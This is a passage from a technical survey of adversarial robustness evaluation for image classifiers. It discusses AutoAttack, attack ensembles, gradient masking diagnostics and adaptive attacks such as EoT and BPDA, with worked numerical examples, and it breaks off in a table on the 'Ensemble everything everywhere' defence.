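On many adversarially trained models, the other three attacks found almost no errors that targeted APGD had missed. For a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, targeted APGD left 59.54% accuracy and the full ensemble left 59.53%, a difference of one image in 10,000. FAB and Square Attack need 7,700 passes for each surviving image, so they used about 46 million passes on this model to find at most one more error. The difference was no more than 0.03 percentage points on 13 of the 25 CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested at ε = 8/255, and no more than 0.3 points on 19. It was zero on the six l2 models.

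The three unmasked models that Melis and colleagues tested are newer and show the same pattern. This is the share of the 1,000 images that each one misclassified after every stage, under l∞, with the running time so far:

| Attacks run so far | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD on cross-entropy | 28.6% in 74 s | 38.8% in 20 s | 40.3% in 213 s |
| + targeted APGD | 32.2% in 556 s | 41.4% in 139 s | 41.8% in 1,392 s |
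| + targeted FAB | 32.2% in 1,258 s | 41.4% in 308 s | 41.9% in 3,110 s |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% in 2,449 s | 41.4% in 548 s | 41.9% in 6,046 s |

The two forms of APGD took about a quarter of the total time. The other attacks took the remaining three quarters and found one more error across the three models. Melis and colleagues would therefore drop both FAB and Square Attack when testing standard robust models.

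The argument for keeping the others is that any one attack may fail on a particular model. Croce and Hein compared each model's accuracy under each attack with its accuracy under the best single attack. The largest gap was 12 points for targeted APGD, 59 for FAB, and about 89 for both APGD on cross-entropy and Square Attack. Every attack failed badly on at least one model, but on each model at least one of the four worked well. FAB was the strongest single attack on five CIFAR-10 models, by 0.4 to 2.4 points, so it has been useful on some defences even though it added almost nothing in the newer study.

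An evaluator could save computation by running both forms of APGD on every image, then trying FAB and Square Attack on only a random sample of the survivors. If neither attack breaks any of 300 sampled images, the evaluator can be 95% confident that they would break fewer than 1% of all the survivors. If 60% of the test images survive APGD, that is less than 0.6 percentage points of robust accuracy. If the attacks do break some of the sample, the evaluator has good reason to run them on all the survivors. The sampled result would not be a standard AutoAttack figure, and comparisons with other models would have to allow for that.

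### Running attacks in a chain

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks by judgement. In *Composite Adversarial Attacks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues instead use a program to search for a chain of attacks, each starting from the image that the previous one produced. After every attack, the program clips or rescales the total change to keep it within ε.

For l∞, the program could choose from six attacks and set the number of steps and the size limit for each. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and varies the best chains found so far, and scored each chain on its success rate and number of gradient evaluations. The search took three days on one graphics processor. The chosen chain had 50 steps of a multi-targeted attack, then 25 more steps of the same attack, then 125 steps on the margin loss.

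On seven CIFAR-10 defences, accuracy was 0.07 to 0.68 points lower under this chain than under AutoAttack. Mao and colleagues report that the chain takes 800 gradient evaluations, not counting the search, or about a sixth of AutoAttack's 4,850. The AutoAttack figure is exactly half of the 9,700 passes counted above, so they apparently count a forward and a backward pass together as one evaluation.

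They illustrate the advantage of a chain with two weak attacks, the fast gradient sign method and a spatial attack that rotates and shifts the image. Taking the better of the two for each image left 56% accuracy, and running one after the other left 30%. But this comparison favours the chain because the chain has a broader threat model. It may both move the image and change its pixels, while each attack in the ensemble may do only one of these.

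The advantage was much smaller under a single l∞ limit, where the total change can't grow. Mao and colleagues also searched for the best parallel ensemble of the same attacks, with the same budget of 800. The chain left 0.2 to 0.9 points less accuracy than that ensemble did, so starting from a near miss seems to help only a little.

### Choosing the ensemble greedily

AutoAE, which Liu, Peng and Tang introduced in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, keeps the attacks separate, as AutoAttack does. It starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and number of iterations with the highest value of

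(increase in success rate) / (iterations added)

The ten images from the earlier example show how a weaker attack can come first if it needs few iterations. Suppose that attacks A and B take 100 iterations each and C takes 20. A and B would each break five images, or 0.05 per iteration, and C would break three, or 0.15 per iteration, so the program picks C first. A and B would now each add three images, so it picks either one next, say A. B then adds only image 6, or 0.01 per iteration.

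An attack never adds more new images to an ensemble's successes than it would add to those of a subset of that ensemble, because the other attacks may already succeed on some of the same images. This property of diminishing returns, called submodularity, guarantees that the greedy method's ensemble achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate that any ensemble from the same pool could reach with the same total number of iterations. Liu and colleagues also state that, without a cap on the total, the expected number of iterations needed to succeed is at most four times the minimum.

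If the best possible ensemble broke 50% of the images, AutoAE could break as few as 32% and still satisfy its guarantee. The guarantee applies only to attacks in the pool and to the model and images used to construct the ensemble.

In practice AutoAE did much better than this. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for l∞ and one for l2, each on a single older CIFAR-10 model, and applied them unchanged to 45 leading defences. The l∞ ensemble consists of APGD on cross-entropy (32 iterations), FAB (63), APGD on DLR (160) and a multi-targeted attack (378). In all but one case, accuracy under AutoAE was no higher than under AutoAttack or the composite attack. In 29 cases it was below the lowest accuracy then known. But the gains were mostly tiny. On 19 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models under l∞, accuracy was less than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's. On five ImageNet models the gains were 0.2 to 1.4 points.

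Neither l∞ search produced an ensemble with a gradient-free attack. Liu and colleagues did not include Square Attack in their pool, but AutoAE would probably not have selected it if they had. The program adds an attack only if it breaks new images on the model used for the construction, and Square Attack usually breaks almost none on adversarially trained models like theirs. For such a search to select a gradient-free attack as a safeguard against gradient masking, an evaluator would have to include models with masked gradients in the construction.

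## What disagreements between the attacks reveal

AutoAttack's combined figure does not show why some attacks succeeded and others failed. To find out, an evaluator can run each attack on the full test set and compare the results. A large difference often points to a particular fault, such as an unsuitable loss or a misleading gradient, and suggests what to try next.

### Five rows from the 2020 evaluation

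Croce and Hein list the accuracy of each of the 49 deterministic models they tested under each attack. The table shows five of the CIFAR-10 networks, developed by Carmon et al., Pang et al., Xiao et al., Chan et al., and Wang and Zhang. The allowed change was 8/255 or almost exactly that.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
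|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% | 62.5% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% | 66.9% |
| Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

The results in Carmon's row are typical of an adversarially trained network with useful gradients. The three gradient attacks are within about two points of one another, Square Attack is seven points behind the best of them, and combining all four adds almost nothing to the best single attack.

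Pang and colleagues trained their network with an alternative to cross-entropy. Its accuracy was 89.48% under APGD on cross-entropy and 0% under targeted APGD on the DLR loss. Both attacks use the same step rule and follow gradients through the same network, so the cross-entropy loss is probably why the first attack failed. The targeted attack also had nine runs instead of one, but extra runs rarely gain more than a few points. An evaluator could have suspected a problem even without the DLR result, because Square Attack beat APGD on cross-entropy by more than 50 points. A second version of the network, with adversarial training, shows a smaller gap, with 57.07% accuracy under cross-entropy and 43.50% under targeted DLR. The model of Atzmon and colleagues also shows a smaller gap, and cross-entropy worked on it only after rescaling.

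On Chan's network, both forms of APGD reduced accuracy to almost zero, while FAB left it at 58.13% and Square Attack at 71.43%. Each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure is closest to the true value. FAB may have failed because it uses the size of the gradient to estimate the distance to the decision boundary. Under an l∞ limit, APGD uses only the gradient's signs, so a gradient with the right signs but the wrong size would distort FAB's estimate without affecting APGD. Square Attack probably needed more queries than it was allowed.

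Wang and Zhang's row is the most misleading. The published accuracy and the results from Square Attack and APGD on cross-entropy are all about 40 points too high. The two attacks work in very different ways, yet their results are within three points of each other, and Square Attack's is almost the same as the published accuracy. An evaluator with only these three figures might have taken them as confirmation.

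In the same row, the attacks also broke different images. FAB was the strongest single attack, but the other three broke 217 images that it missed, or 2.17% of the test set. When robust accuracy against all the attacks combined is well below the figure for each attack alone, none of them has found all the errors, and a longer or different attack may find more.

### Why k-winners-take-all misleads a gradient

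Xiao's row is the only one of the five in which Square Attack beat every gradient attack. The defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest activations (the numbers that a layer's units compute) in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which units are among the k largest, and the output then jumps.

Suppose a layer has three units with activations of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.9, and k is 2, so the layer passes on (3.0, 2.0, 0). Suppose also that the second unit's output adds to the margin and the third's subtracts from it, so together they contribute 2.0. A slight change to the image moves the activations to 3.0, 1.95 and 1.96. The layer now passes on (3.0, 0, 1.96), and their combined contribution falls to −1.96.

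Before the change, the third unit's output was zero, so it did not affect the gradient. The gradient reflected only the small fall in the second unit, which implied that the margin would drop by 0.05, but it dropped by 3.96. An attack that follows the gradient cannot predict this jump, and it may also trigger jumps that raise the margin.

On Goodfellow's staircase, the gradient is zero and PGD does not move. On this network, the gradient is usually nonzero, so PGD and APGD move, but the direction is reliable only until the next switch between units, which is probably very close because every layer has many units. FAB is affected most because it treats the scores as linear and calculates from them how far to move. It found no errors on this network. APGD still broke more than half of the images that the network had classified correctly, perhaps partly because its large early steps test widely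 separated points. Square Attack benefits as much from a jump that lowers the margin as it would from a smooth slope.

The combined figure of 18.50% was still much too high. Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, up to 20 times its usual budget, and accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%. The smaller test set can't explain the drop, because sampling error on 500 images is only about two or three points. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues brought accuracy down to about 0% with an attack designed for the defence. Square Attack's success in the standard run was therefore a good reason to keep attacking, but 20.44% was a poor estimate of the defence's robustness.

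### When Square Attack wins and when it loses

Square Attack uses less information than a gradient attack. If it breaks images that the gradient attacks did not, those attacks missed errors, and the evaluator's next step is to find out why.

On 16 of the 49 models, Square Attack reduced accuracy more than APGD with the cross-entropy loss. On seven of these, including Pang's two networks and Wang and Zhang's, targeted APGD did at least as well as Square Attack, so the gradients were still useful with a better loss and a choice of targets. On the other nine, k-winners-take-all and eight MNIST models, Square Attack beat all three gradient attacks.

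A defence can still be highly robust when Square Attack clearly beats the gradient attacks on it. One of the eight MNIST models, by Zhang and colleagues, comes with a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. Its measured robust accuracy was 94.88% under targeted APGD, 93.97% under Square Attack and 93.96% under all four attacks together. The true figure therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, so the gradient attacks overestimated this model's robustness by only 0.9 to 1.6 points.

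A result is much harder to interpret when Square Attack does worse than the gradient attacks. The gradients may be sound, or they may be masked and Square Attack may be failing too. In 2019, Pang and colleagues published a defence that combines several networks. On one version, each of the three gradient attacks left less than 0.2% accuracy, while Square Attack missed nearly every error and left 88.55%. If that model's gradients had also been masked, all four attacks could have left high accuracy, and nothing in their results would have looked suspicious. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) also reports that developers can easily defeat Square Attack by combining masked models at random.

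A win for Square Attack over the gradient attacks is stronger evidence of masked gradients than a loss is evidence against them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of new defences have masked gradients, and that Square Attack wins on 60% of those and on 2% of the rest. Among 1,000 defences, it would win on 120 masked models and 16 others, so a win would raise the probability of masking from 20% to 88%. It would lose on 80 masked models and 784 others, so a loss would lower the probability only to 9%, and would lower it less if Square Attack missed more of the masked models.

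### Two published uses of the comparison

Many papers on defences now use a black-box attack to check for masking. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) applied this check to their own defence and to two older ones. All three are added to a network that is already trained.

The paper's own method runs the network twice, first to get a provisional class and then keeping mainly the units that matter for that class. Of the two older defences, CAAA shifts each image in a direction that makes the network more confident of its first prediction, while SODEF inserts a block before the final classifier that is meant to damp small disturbances.

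Kulkarni and Weng tested the defences on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Besides AutoAttack and Square Attack, they used RayS, which uses only the predicted label. They also took the worst case for each image across nine attacks. For six of the nine, they generated the adversarial examples on the undefended network and then tested them on the defended one.

| Defence added | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with more steps and restarts | Square Attack alone | RayS | Worst of nine attacks |
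|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.50% | 52.45% | 59.23% | 59.94% | 52.45% |
| CAAA | 75.51% | 74.61% | 78.51% | 60.14% | 52.45% |
| SODEF | 64.11% | 55.09% | 59.54% | 82.06% | 52.95% |
| Kulkarni and Weng | 54.81% | 53.87% | 61.76% | 85.00% | 53.36% |

The last row is for the faster of two versions of their method. Kulkarni and Weng conclude that CAAA and SODEF both mask gradients, and the worst-case results support this. However, their text credits Square Attack with exposing CAAA and RayS with exposing SODEF, but in their results RayS exposed CAAA and Square Attack exposed SODEF.

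The mix-up matters because CAAA passes the Square Attack check. Square Attack left three points more accuracy than AutoAttack did, as it would on a model with sound gradients. Yet AutoAttack had overestimated CAAA's robustness by 23 points, and in the worst case the defence made the original network no more robust.

CAAA probably misleads Square Attack by changing the scores without changing many labels. With or without CAAA, the network has 85.71% accuracy on ordinary images and RayS gives nearly the same result. Raising the score of the predicted class would make the margin a poor guide for Square Attack, but it would not affect an attack that uses only labels. It also would not correct the label of an image that the network already misclassifies, which may be why the six transferred attacks worked so well, leaving accuracy between 52.5% and 60.0%.

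SODEF fails the check, since Square Attack alone left it with almost five points less accuracy than AutoAttack did. This is odd because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so it should not leave more accuracy than Square Attack alone. The separate run may have used more queries or restarts. The setups may also not have been identical, since SODEF's accuracy on ordinary images is 84.44% in one of the paper's comparisons and 84.86% in another.

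Kulkarni and Weng take Square Attack's weaker result on their own defence as a sign that the gradients are not masked. This is weak evidence, especially as the defence adds random noise to the image in its first run, which makes Square Attack less effective. The nine-attack result is more informative and shows a gain of only 0.9 points over the undefended network. On a second network, worst-case accuracy was 56.12% both with no defence and with the defence minus its noise, and 57.46% with the noise included. Some of the remaining gain may therefore come from a random model being harder to attack.

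*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion from less evidence. Its defence protects a network that classifies Windows programs from 2,381 numerical features. The defence estimates the network's uncertainty from ten random runs and rounds the features more coarsely when uncertainty is high. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues identified both rounding and randomness as causes of gradient masking.

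Gradient attacks succeeded on 31.2% to 37.2% of samples, Square Attack on 24.3%, and HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, on 18.7%. An attack adapted to the defence succeeded on 31.5%. It used a smooth substitute for the defence's rounding and averaged gradients over random runs. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi infer from these similar results that the defence has "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking".

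The results don't support this inference. On Wang and Zhang's network, a gradient attack and Square Attack gave closely matching results, and both were badly wrong. Square Attack is also a questionable test for malware data. Its patches suit the small filters of an image network, but neighbouring malware features need not be related, and the defended network has no such filters.

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi report how often the gradient attacks succeed on the undefended network (72.3% on average), but they don't report this for the black-box attacks. If Square Attack also succeeds on about 24% of samples without the defence, we can't use its result to judge the defence.

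The adapted attack did worse than ordinary PGD, which succeeded 35.2% of the time, even though it should have been the strongest. This suggests that it had too few steps or poor settings, although different limits on how much each attack could change the input could also explain the result. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi attribute the defence's performance against one gradient attack to "gradient disruption" from the rounding, which describes gradient masking. The defence may still provide some real robustness, but measuring how much would require a stronger adapted attack.

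### Cheap follow-up checks

An evaluator who suspects that an attack has failed can check this without designing a new attack. A hundred images are often enough, because the aim is to detect a large failure, not to measure accuracy precisely.

The simplest check is to allow a very large change. With an l∞ limit of half the brightness range, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network must then assign every image the same class, and because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. With a limit of the full range, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so robust accuracy must be zero if the network ever predicts more than one class. In the ballot study, APGD on cross-entropy left one network with 100% accuracy at this limit, which proved that the attack had failed.

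Plotting accuracy against ε adds more detail, since the true curve can never rise. Kulkarni and Weng ran AutoAttack at four limits:

| ε | Undefended network | With their defence |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 71.10% | 71.63% |
| 8/255 | 52.50% | 54.81% |
| 16/255 | 17.93% | 20.00% |
| 32/255 | 0.52% | 0.71% |

Both curves fall steadily almost to zero, so the attack has not failed outright. But errors are so common at 32/255 that even a poor search may find one for nearly every image. The same search could still miss many of the rarer errors at 8/255.

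More iterations and restarts help when an attack has stopped too early. Kulkarni and Weng doubled APGD's iterations to 200, gave APGD and FAB ten restarts, and gave Square Attack five. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by nine points for SODEF, a clear sign that the standard result was unreliable. It fell by only 0.9 points for CAAA, about the same as for Kulkarni and Weng's own defence. CAAA passed this check, as it had the Square Attack one, because searching longer with the same misleading information hardly helped.

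Kulkarni and Weng also mapped the loss around an image by moving it in two directions, one along the sign of the gradient and the other at right angles to it. For their own defence, the surface was smooth, and the loss was nowhere on it higher than along the gradient. They describe this mapping as a brute-force search of the allowed set, but it covers only two of the image's 3,072 dimensions, so it could easily miss errors.

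Transferring adversarial examples from the undefended network is probably the best low-compute check of a defence added to an existing network. This was the check that showed that CAAA gives no protection in the worst case.

### The warnings built into AutoAttack

Croce and Hein added automatic checks to AutoAttack's code in September 2021 to warn evaluators when the standard version may be unsuitable or too weak. Most run on the first batch of images before any attack starts, and the last runs after Square Attack.

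| What the code looks for | Why the standard result may be unreliable |
|---|---|
| Different outputs for the same image | Noise disrupts FAB and Square Attack, so the evaluator should use the rand version |
| Outputs that look like probabilities | Probabilities can round to 0 or 1 and erase the gradient, so the attacks need the raw scores |
| Too few classes | The targeted DLR loss needs at least four classes, and nine targets need ten |
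| Optimisation during classification | Gradients through such a process are expensive and often inaccurate |
| A further fall in accuracy under Square Attack | The gradient attacks missed errors that a black-box search could find |

These checks cover different failures. CAAA would probably not have triggered the Square Attack warning, but it adjusts each image by optimisation before classifying it, so the check for optimisation should have flagged it. The noise in Kulkarni and Weng's defence should trigger the first warning.

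The code logs a warning and continues, so the evaluator still gets a robust accuracy figure and may be tempted to report it without the warning. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that flags potentially unreliable AutoAttack results. They then run attacks adapted to the flagged defences and encourage others to do the same.

### Masking that depends on the training settings

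Skipping these checks is risky even for a well-known training method such as TRADES. The original TRADES network for CIFAR-10 had ordinary results in the 2020 evaluation, with 55.28% accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy, 53.10% under targeted APGD, 53.45% under FAB and 59.43% under Square Attack. But on the masked TRADES network of Li and colleagues, Square Attack was far stronger than any gradient attack.

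Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that Li and colleagues linked the masking to the batch size, the learning rate and the weight on the TRADES penalty (β). They also found that masking could appear or disappear when only the random seed changed, so a developer needs to check each trained network, even if an earlier one with the same settings showed no masking.

Talluri's own testing software looks for masking with a measure called the first-order stationarity condition (FOSC). It estimates how much further the loss could rise within the allowed set if the current gradient were accurate everywhere. For an l∞ limit, ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, it is

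FOSC = ε · (sum of the absolute values in ∇L) − (sum of each pixel's change so far × its gradient)

Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels and the image has one pixel value, with a gradient of 0.5 per level. If the attack has already raised the value by 8 levels, FOSC is 8 × 0.5 − 8 × 0.5 = 0, and the attack can gain nothing more by following the gradient. If it has raised the value by only 2 levels, FOSC is 8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. A high FOSC at the end of an attack shows that the search has not converged, possibly because the loss is too irregular to climb.

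A low FOSC is less informative. On Goodfellow's staircase the gradient is zero, so FOSC is zero even though PGD has made no progress. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the software flagged for masking on the RobustBench leaderboard did have it. That suggests few false alarms, but it does not show how many masked models the software failed to flag.

Some failures may affect every gradient attack in the ensemble without triggering a warning. Talluri describes imbalanced gradients, in which one term of the loss dominates the direction of the attack. For example, if the correct class's score has a much larger gradient than the wrong class's score, an attack on the margin loss mainly lowers the correct class's score, even when raising the other would cause an error. According to Talluri, Margin Decomposition, an attack made for this problem, was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20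 defended models.

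## When a fixed ensemble fails and the attack must be built for the defence

A warning from AutoAttack's code means that the standard evaluation may overestimate the defence's robustness. To get a better estimate, the evaluator usually has to write an adaptive attack, which is designed for one particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. Tramèr and colleagues wrote such attacks for thirteen defences in 2020. Most of the developers had already tested their defences with their own adaptive attacks, but these had been too weak.

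### What AutoAttack misses

Tramèr and colleagues argued that AutoAttack could not have replaced this work. Their attacks were stronger than AutoAttack on k-winners-take-all, ME-Net (which rebuilds each image from a random subset of its pixels) and at least two other defences.

An evaluator can't apply AutoAttack to some defences at all. Five of the thirteen try to detect and reject adversarial examples. An attack on these has to change the predicted class and avoid detection, but AutoAttack's losses cover only the first goal. One other defence protects a speech recogniser, and another assumes a limit on how many pixels an attacker may change rather than on how much each pixel may change.

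They also described a simple way to build a useless defence that AutoAttack would fail to break, by adding a layer that masks the gradient to a model on which FAB and Square Attack do badly. Chan's network from the 2020 evaluation would suit, because APGD broke it almost completely while Square Attack left about 71% accuracy. Rounding the pixel values to 8-bit precision, as in Goodfellow's example, would disable APGD and FAB. Only Square Attack would still work, and AutoAttack would probably measure about 70% robust accuracy for a network whose true figure is below 0.3%. AutoAttack's built-in warning about Square Attack should catch this version, but not one on which Square Attack also failed.

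Croce and Hein write that AutoAttack should become the minimal test for any new defence, but that it is not the ultimate attack. They recommend it because it needs no tuning and a moderate amount of computation. On that view, a defence that passes AutoAttack still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, though one that fails needs no further testing. RobustBench also treats AutoAttack and adaptive attacks as complementary.

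The two teams differ more on how far to trust a defence that withstands AutoAttack. Most of the models in the 2020 evaluation of AutoAttack were adversarially trained, which changes a network's weights but not the procedure it uses to classify an image. Tramèr and colleagues excluded such models from their study because standard attacks usually work on them. AutoAttack's good record therefore comes mostly from the models that least need an adaptive attack.

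### How evaluators build an adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues began each attack by reading the defence's paper and code and guessing why the original evaluation might have failed. They then wrote a loss that suited the defence and that gradient descent could optimise, and revised it after each failed attempt. They kept every attack as close to plain gradient descent as they could, because it is easier to see why a simple attack has failed.

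One defence combined several random encoders, four loss terms for each class and a detector. Its developers had attacked all the parts together and found no adversarial examples, even with large changes to the input. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four terms had much influence on the class scores. They attacked that term, added a step to get past the detector, and reduced the defence's accuracy to 1%.

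Detectors need a different kind of loss. *The Odds Are Odd*, a defence from 2019, compares the scores for an image with the scores for the same image plus random noise. The two sets are similar for an ordinary image. Some attacks produce examples that stop working when the noise is added, while PGD tends to produce examples that the noise affects less than it affects ordinary images. Either difference gives the attack away. Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image x* from another class and looked for an altered image x′, within the allowed limit, that minimised

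‖ z(x′) − z(x*) ‖²

where z stands for the list of class scores. If the two lists match closely, the model assigns x′ to the wrong class, and the detector sees scores typical of an ordinary image. This reduced accuracy to 17% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and averaging over the noise reduced it to 0%.

Adding a detection penalty to an ordinary loss can make an attack favour a failed input over a successful one. Suppose a detector rejects images with an alarm score above 3, and the attack maximises the margin loss minus the alarm score. One candidate has a margin loss of −1 and an alarm score of 0, for a total of −1. Another has a margin loss of 0.5 and an alarm score of 2, for a total of −1.5. The first has the higher total, but only the second is a successful attack, because the model misclassifies it and the detector accepts it. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss inconsistent. Even a perfect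 optimiser could fail with it, so more steps and restarts would not help.

### Averaging over a defence's randomness

A randomised defence draws new random numbers, r, every time it classifies an image. It may add noise, resize the image or choose among several networks. The attacker can't know the next draw and so looks for one altered image z that raises the average loss:

maximise E[ L(g(z, r), c) ] over z, subject to the usual limits

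E stands for the average over all possible draws. The gradient of this average is the average of the gradients, which Expectation over Transformation (EoT) estimates from N runs of the model:

gradient ≈ (1/N) · ( ∇L(g(z, r₁), c) + … + ∇L(g(z, r_N), c) )

The number of runs matters because an l∞ attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel value is 1, and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single run gives the right sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 20 runs divides the standard deviation by √20, to about 1.1, and gives the right sign 81% of the time. Averaging 100 runs raises this to 98%.

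Croce and Hein tested ME-Net, which had a published robust accuracy of 40.8% without adversarial training and 52.8% with it. AutoAttack with EoT lowered these figures to 18.2% and 26.3%. It lowered the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' ensemble of noisy networks less, from 51.48% to 45.56%. EoT clearly helped, but these results are still upper bounds on robust accuracy, and Tramèr and colleagues reached a lower one on ME-Net.

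Randomness also makes it harder to decide which images to attack. A randomised model may misclassify an unaltered image on one run and classify it correctly on the next, so an evaluator who drops the image after the first error can miscount its contribution to average accuracy.

### Replacing the part that blocks the gradient

EoT averages out noise in the gradient, but it doesn't help when the gradient is always zero. If one part of a model blocks the gradient, the evaluator can replace that part with a differentiable approximation when computing the attack direction. Athalye and colleagues named this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) and used it against thermometer encoding.

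Write the defended model as f(g(x)), where g prepares the image and f classifies it. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is

∇ₓL = J(x)ᵀ · ∇L(f(u)), evaluated at u = g(x)

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of each output of g with respect to each pixel value. If g rounds its input, every entry of J is zero almost everywhere, so multiplying by J makes the gradient from f zero. BPDA runs the true g in the forward pass and, in the backward pass, replaces J with the derivatives of a smooth function that resembles g. When g(x) is close to x, the simplest choice is the identity function, which passes the gradient from f through unchanged.

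On Goodfellow's staircase, PGD stayed at 0.43 because the slope was zero. The rounding step is g, and f returns the rounded value as the loss, so its slope is 1. Replacing J with the identity gives PGD a slope of 1, so it moves to 0.63. The true model rounds this up to 0.7, above the threshold of 0.6, and makes an error.

The best substitute depends on the defence. Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), compared the identity function with two small networks trained to imitate the part of the defence that blocks gradients. On thermometer encoding, a 50-step APGD attack left 18.5% accuracy with the identity and 3.7% with a two-layer network, which can represent the encoding's sharp bends. On a defence that used JPEG compression, the identity worked better, leaving 9.6% accuracy compared with 14.9% for a trained network. A compressed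 image already looks much like the original, and the trained network may have overfitted its limited training data.

A transfer attack goes further by removing or replacing the troublesome part altogether. The evaluator attacks this simplified model and tests the resulting images on the full defence. Croce and Hein did this with JEM, a classifier whose variants refine an image with random steps before classifying it. They attacked the version without those steps and tested the images on the version with ten, where robust accuracy fell from a published 47.6% to 9.92%. Unlike BPDA, the transfer attack can't use the true output of g to guide each step, but its search also can't be disturbed by irregular outputs from the full defence.

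### A front end that defeats each attack in turn

To pass a fixed ensemble, a useless defence needs one component that defeats gradient attacks and another that defeats Square Attack. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa built such a model in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. They placed a small denoising network in front of a classifier and trained only this front end, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data. The learning rate was around one millionth, so the front end barely changed the images.

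This front end masked the gradient even though no part of it rounds its input or lacks a derivative. It also has a direct connection from input to output, which usually helps gradients pass through a network. With the front end, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50-step PGD with five restarts, compared with 0% without it. Square Attack reduced the defended model's accuracy to 1%, and PGD with BPDA reduced it to 0%.

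To stop Square Attack, they combined three such models and chose one at random for each classification. The next table shows the result for classifiers also adversarially trained with small changes of 2/255. The attacks could change each pixel by 8/255, and the test used 500 images.

| Attacks run so far | One model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| APGD on cross-entropy | 92.6% | 93.8% |
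| + APGD on DLR | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| + targeted FAB | 92.4% | Not run |
| + Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Separate transfer attack | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The transfer attack ran APGD on the classifiers without their front ends and then submitted the resulting images to the complete models. It worked because the front ends left images almost unchanged, so an image that fooled a bare classifier usually fooled the complete model.

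APGD and FAB failed against both the single model and the ensemble because of the front end. Square Attack broke more than half of the single model's remaining images, but almost none of the ensemble's. An experiment with ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers shows that random selection made Square Attack fail, while the front ends made PGD fail. Without front ends, choosing randomly among three classifiers kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack but only 2% under PGD. With front ends, it kept 74% under Square Attack and 89% under PGD.

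AutoAttack's code logs a warning when a model's outputs are random, and recommends the rand version. Following that advice would have made the evaluation slightly worse, because the rand version contains only the two forms of APGD, which left 92.4% accuracy. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack themselves. A test with very large changes to the images would have been more useful. Accuracy on their front-end models stayed above zero even at ε = 1, where an attacker can replace an image with any other, so the gradient attack had plainly failed.

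AutoAttack can still work against a random ensemble when the individual gradients are sound. Boytsov and colleagues also combined three networks with different architectures and no front ends. Ordinary PGD left this ensemble with 64% accuracy, although its members averaged only 30%. AutoAttack with averaged gradients reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 29%.

A model may also be random by accident. Some networks are trained with dropout, which switches off a random set of units, and dropout stays on during the test if the developer forgets to take the network out of training mode. RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models, but a developer can still run AutoAttack on one and publish the result.

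### Breaking "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" that seemed to have better evidence behind it. It had high accuracy under AutoAttack, and its gradients looked meaningful to people. For example, an attack that started from a blank image and aimed for the class "cat" produced cat-like features. Robust networks often have gradients like this, which suggested that the defence's gradients were sound.

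The defence makes several copies of an image at different resolutions and adds random noise to each. It then takes class scores from several layers of the network and combines them with an operation called CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across the layers from all of that class's values. It returns the third-highest result for each class.

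CrossMax can make a gradient misleading, as a small example shows. Suppose three layers give classes A and B the scores (5, 3), (4, 1) and (2, 6), and CrossMax returns the second-highest value instead of the third. The first subtraction gives (0, −2), (0, −3) and (−4, 0). The second changes nothing, because each class already has a highest value of 0. The second-highest values are 0 for A and −2 for B, so A wins. The −2 comes from the first layer alone, so the gradient contains no information about how to raise B's score in the second layer. The gradient of a plain average would reflect all three layers.

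In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked it in stages. They used 100 test images, an l∞ limit of 8/255 and ten runs for each result.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
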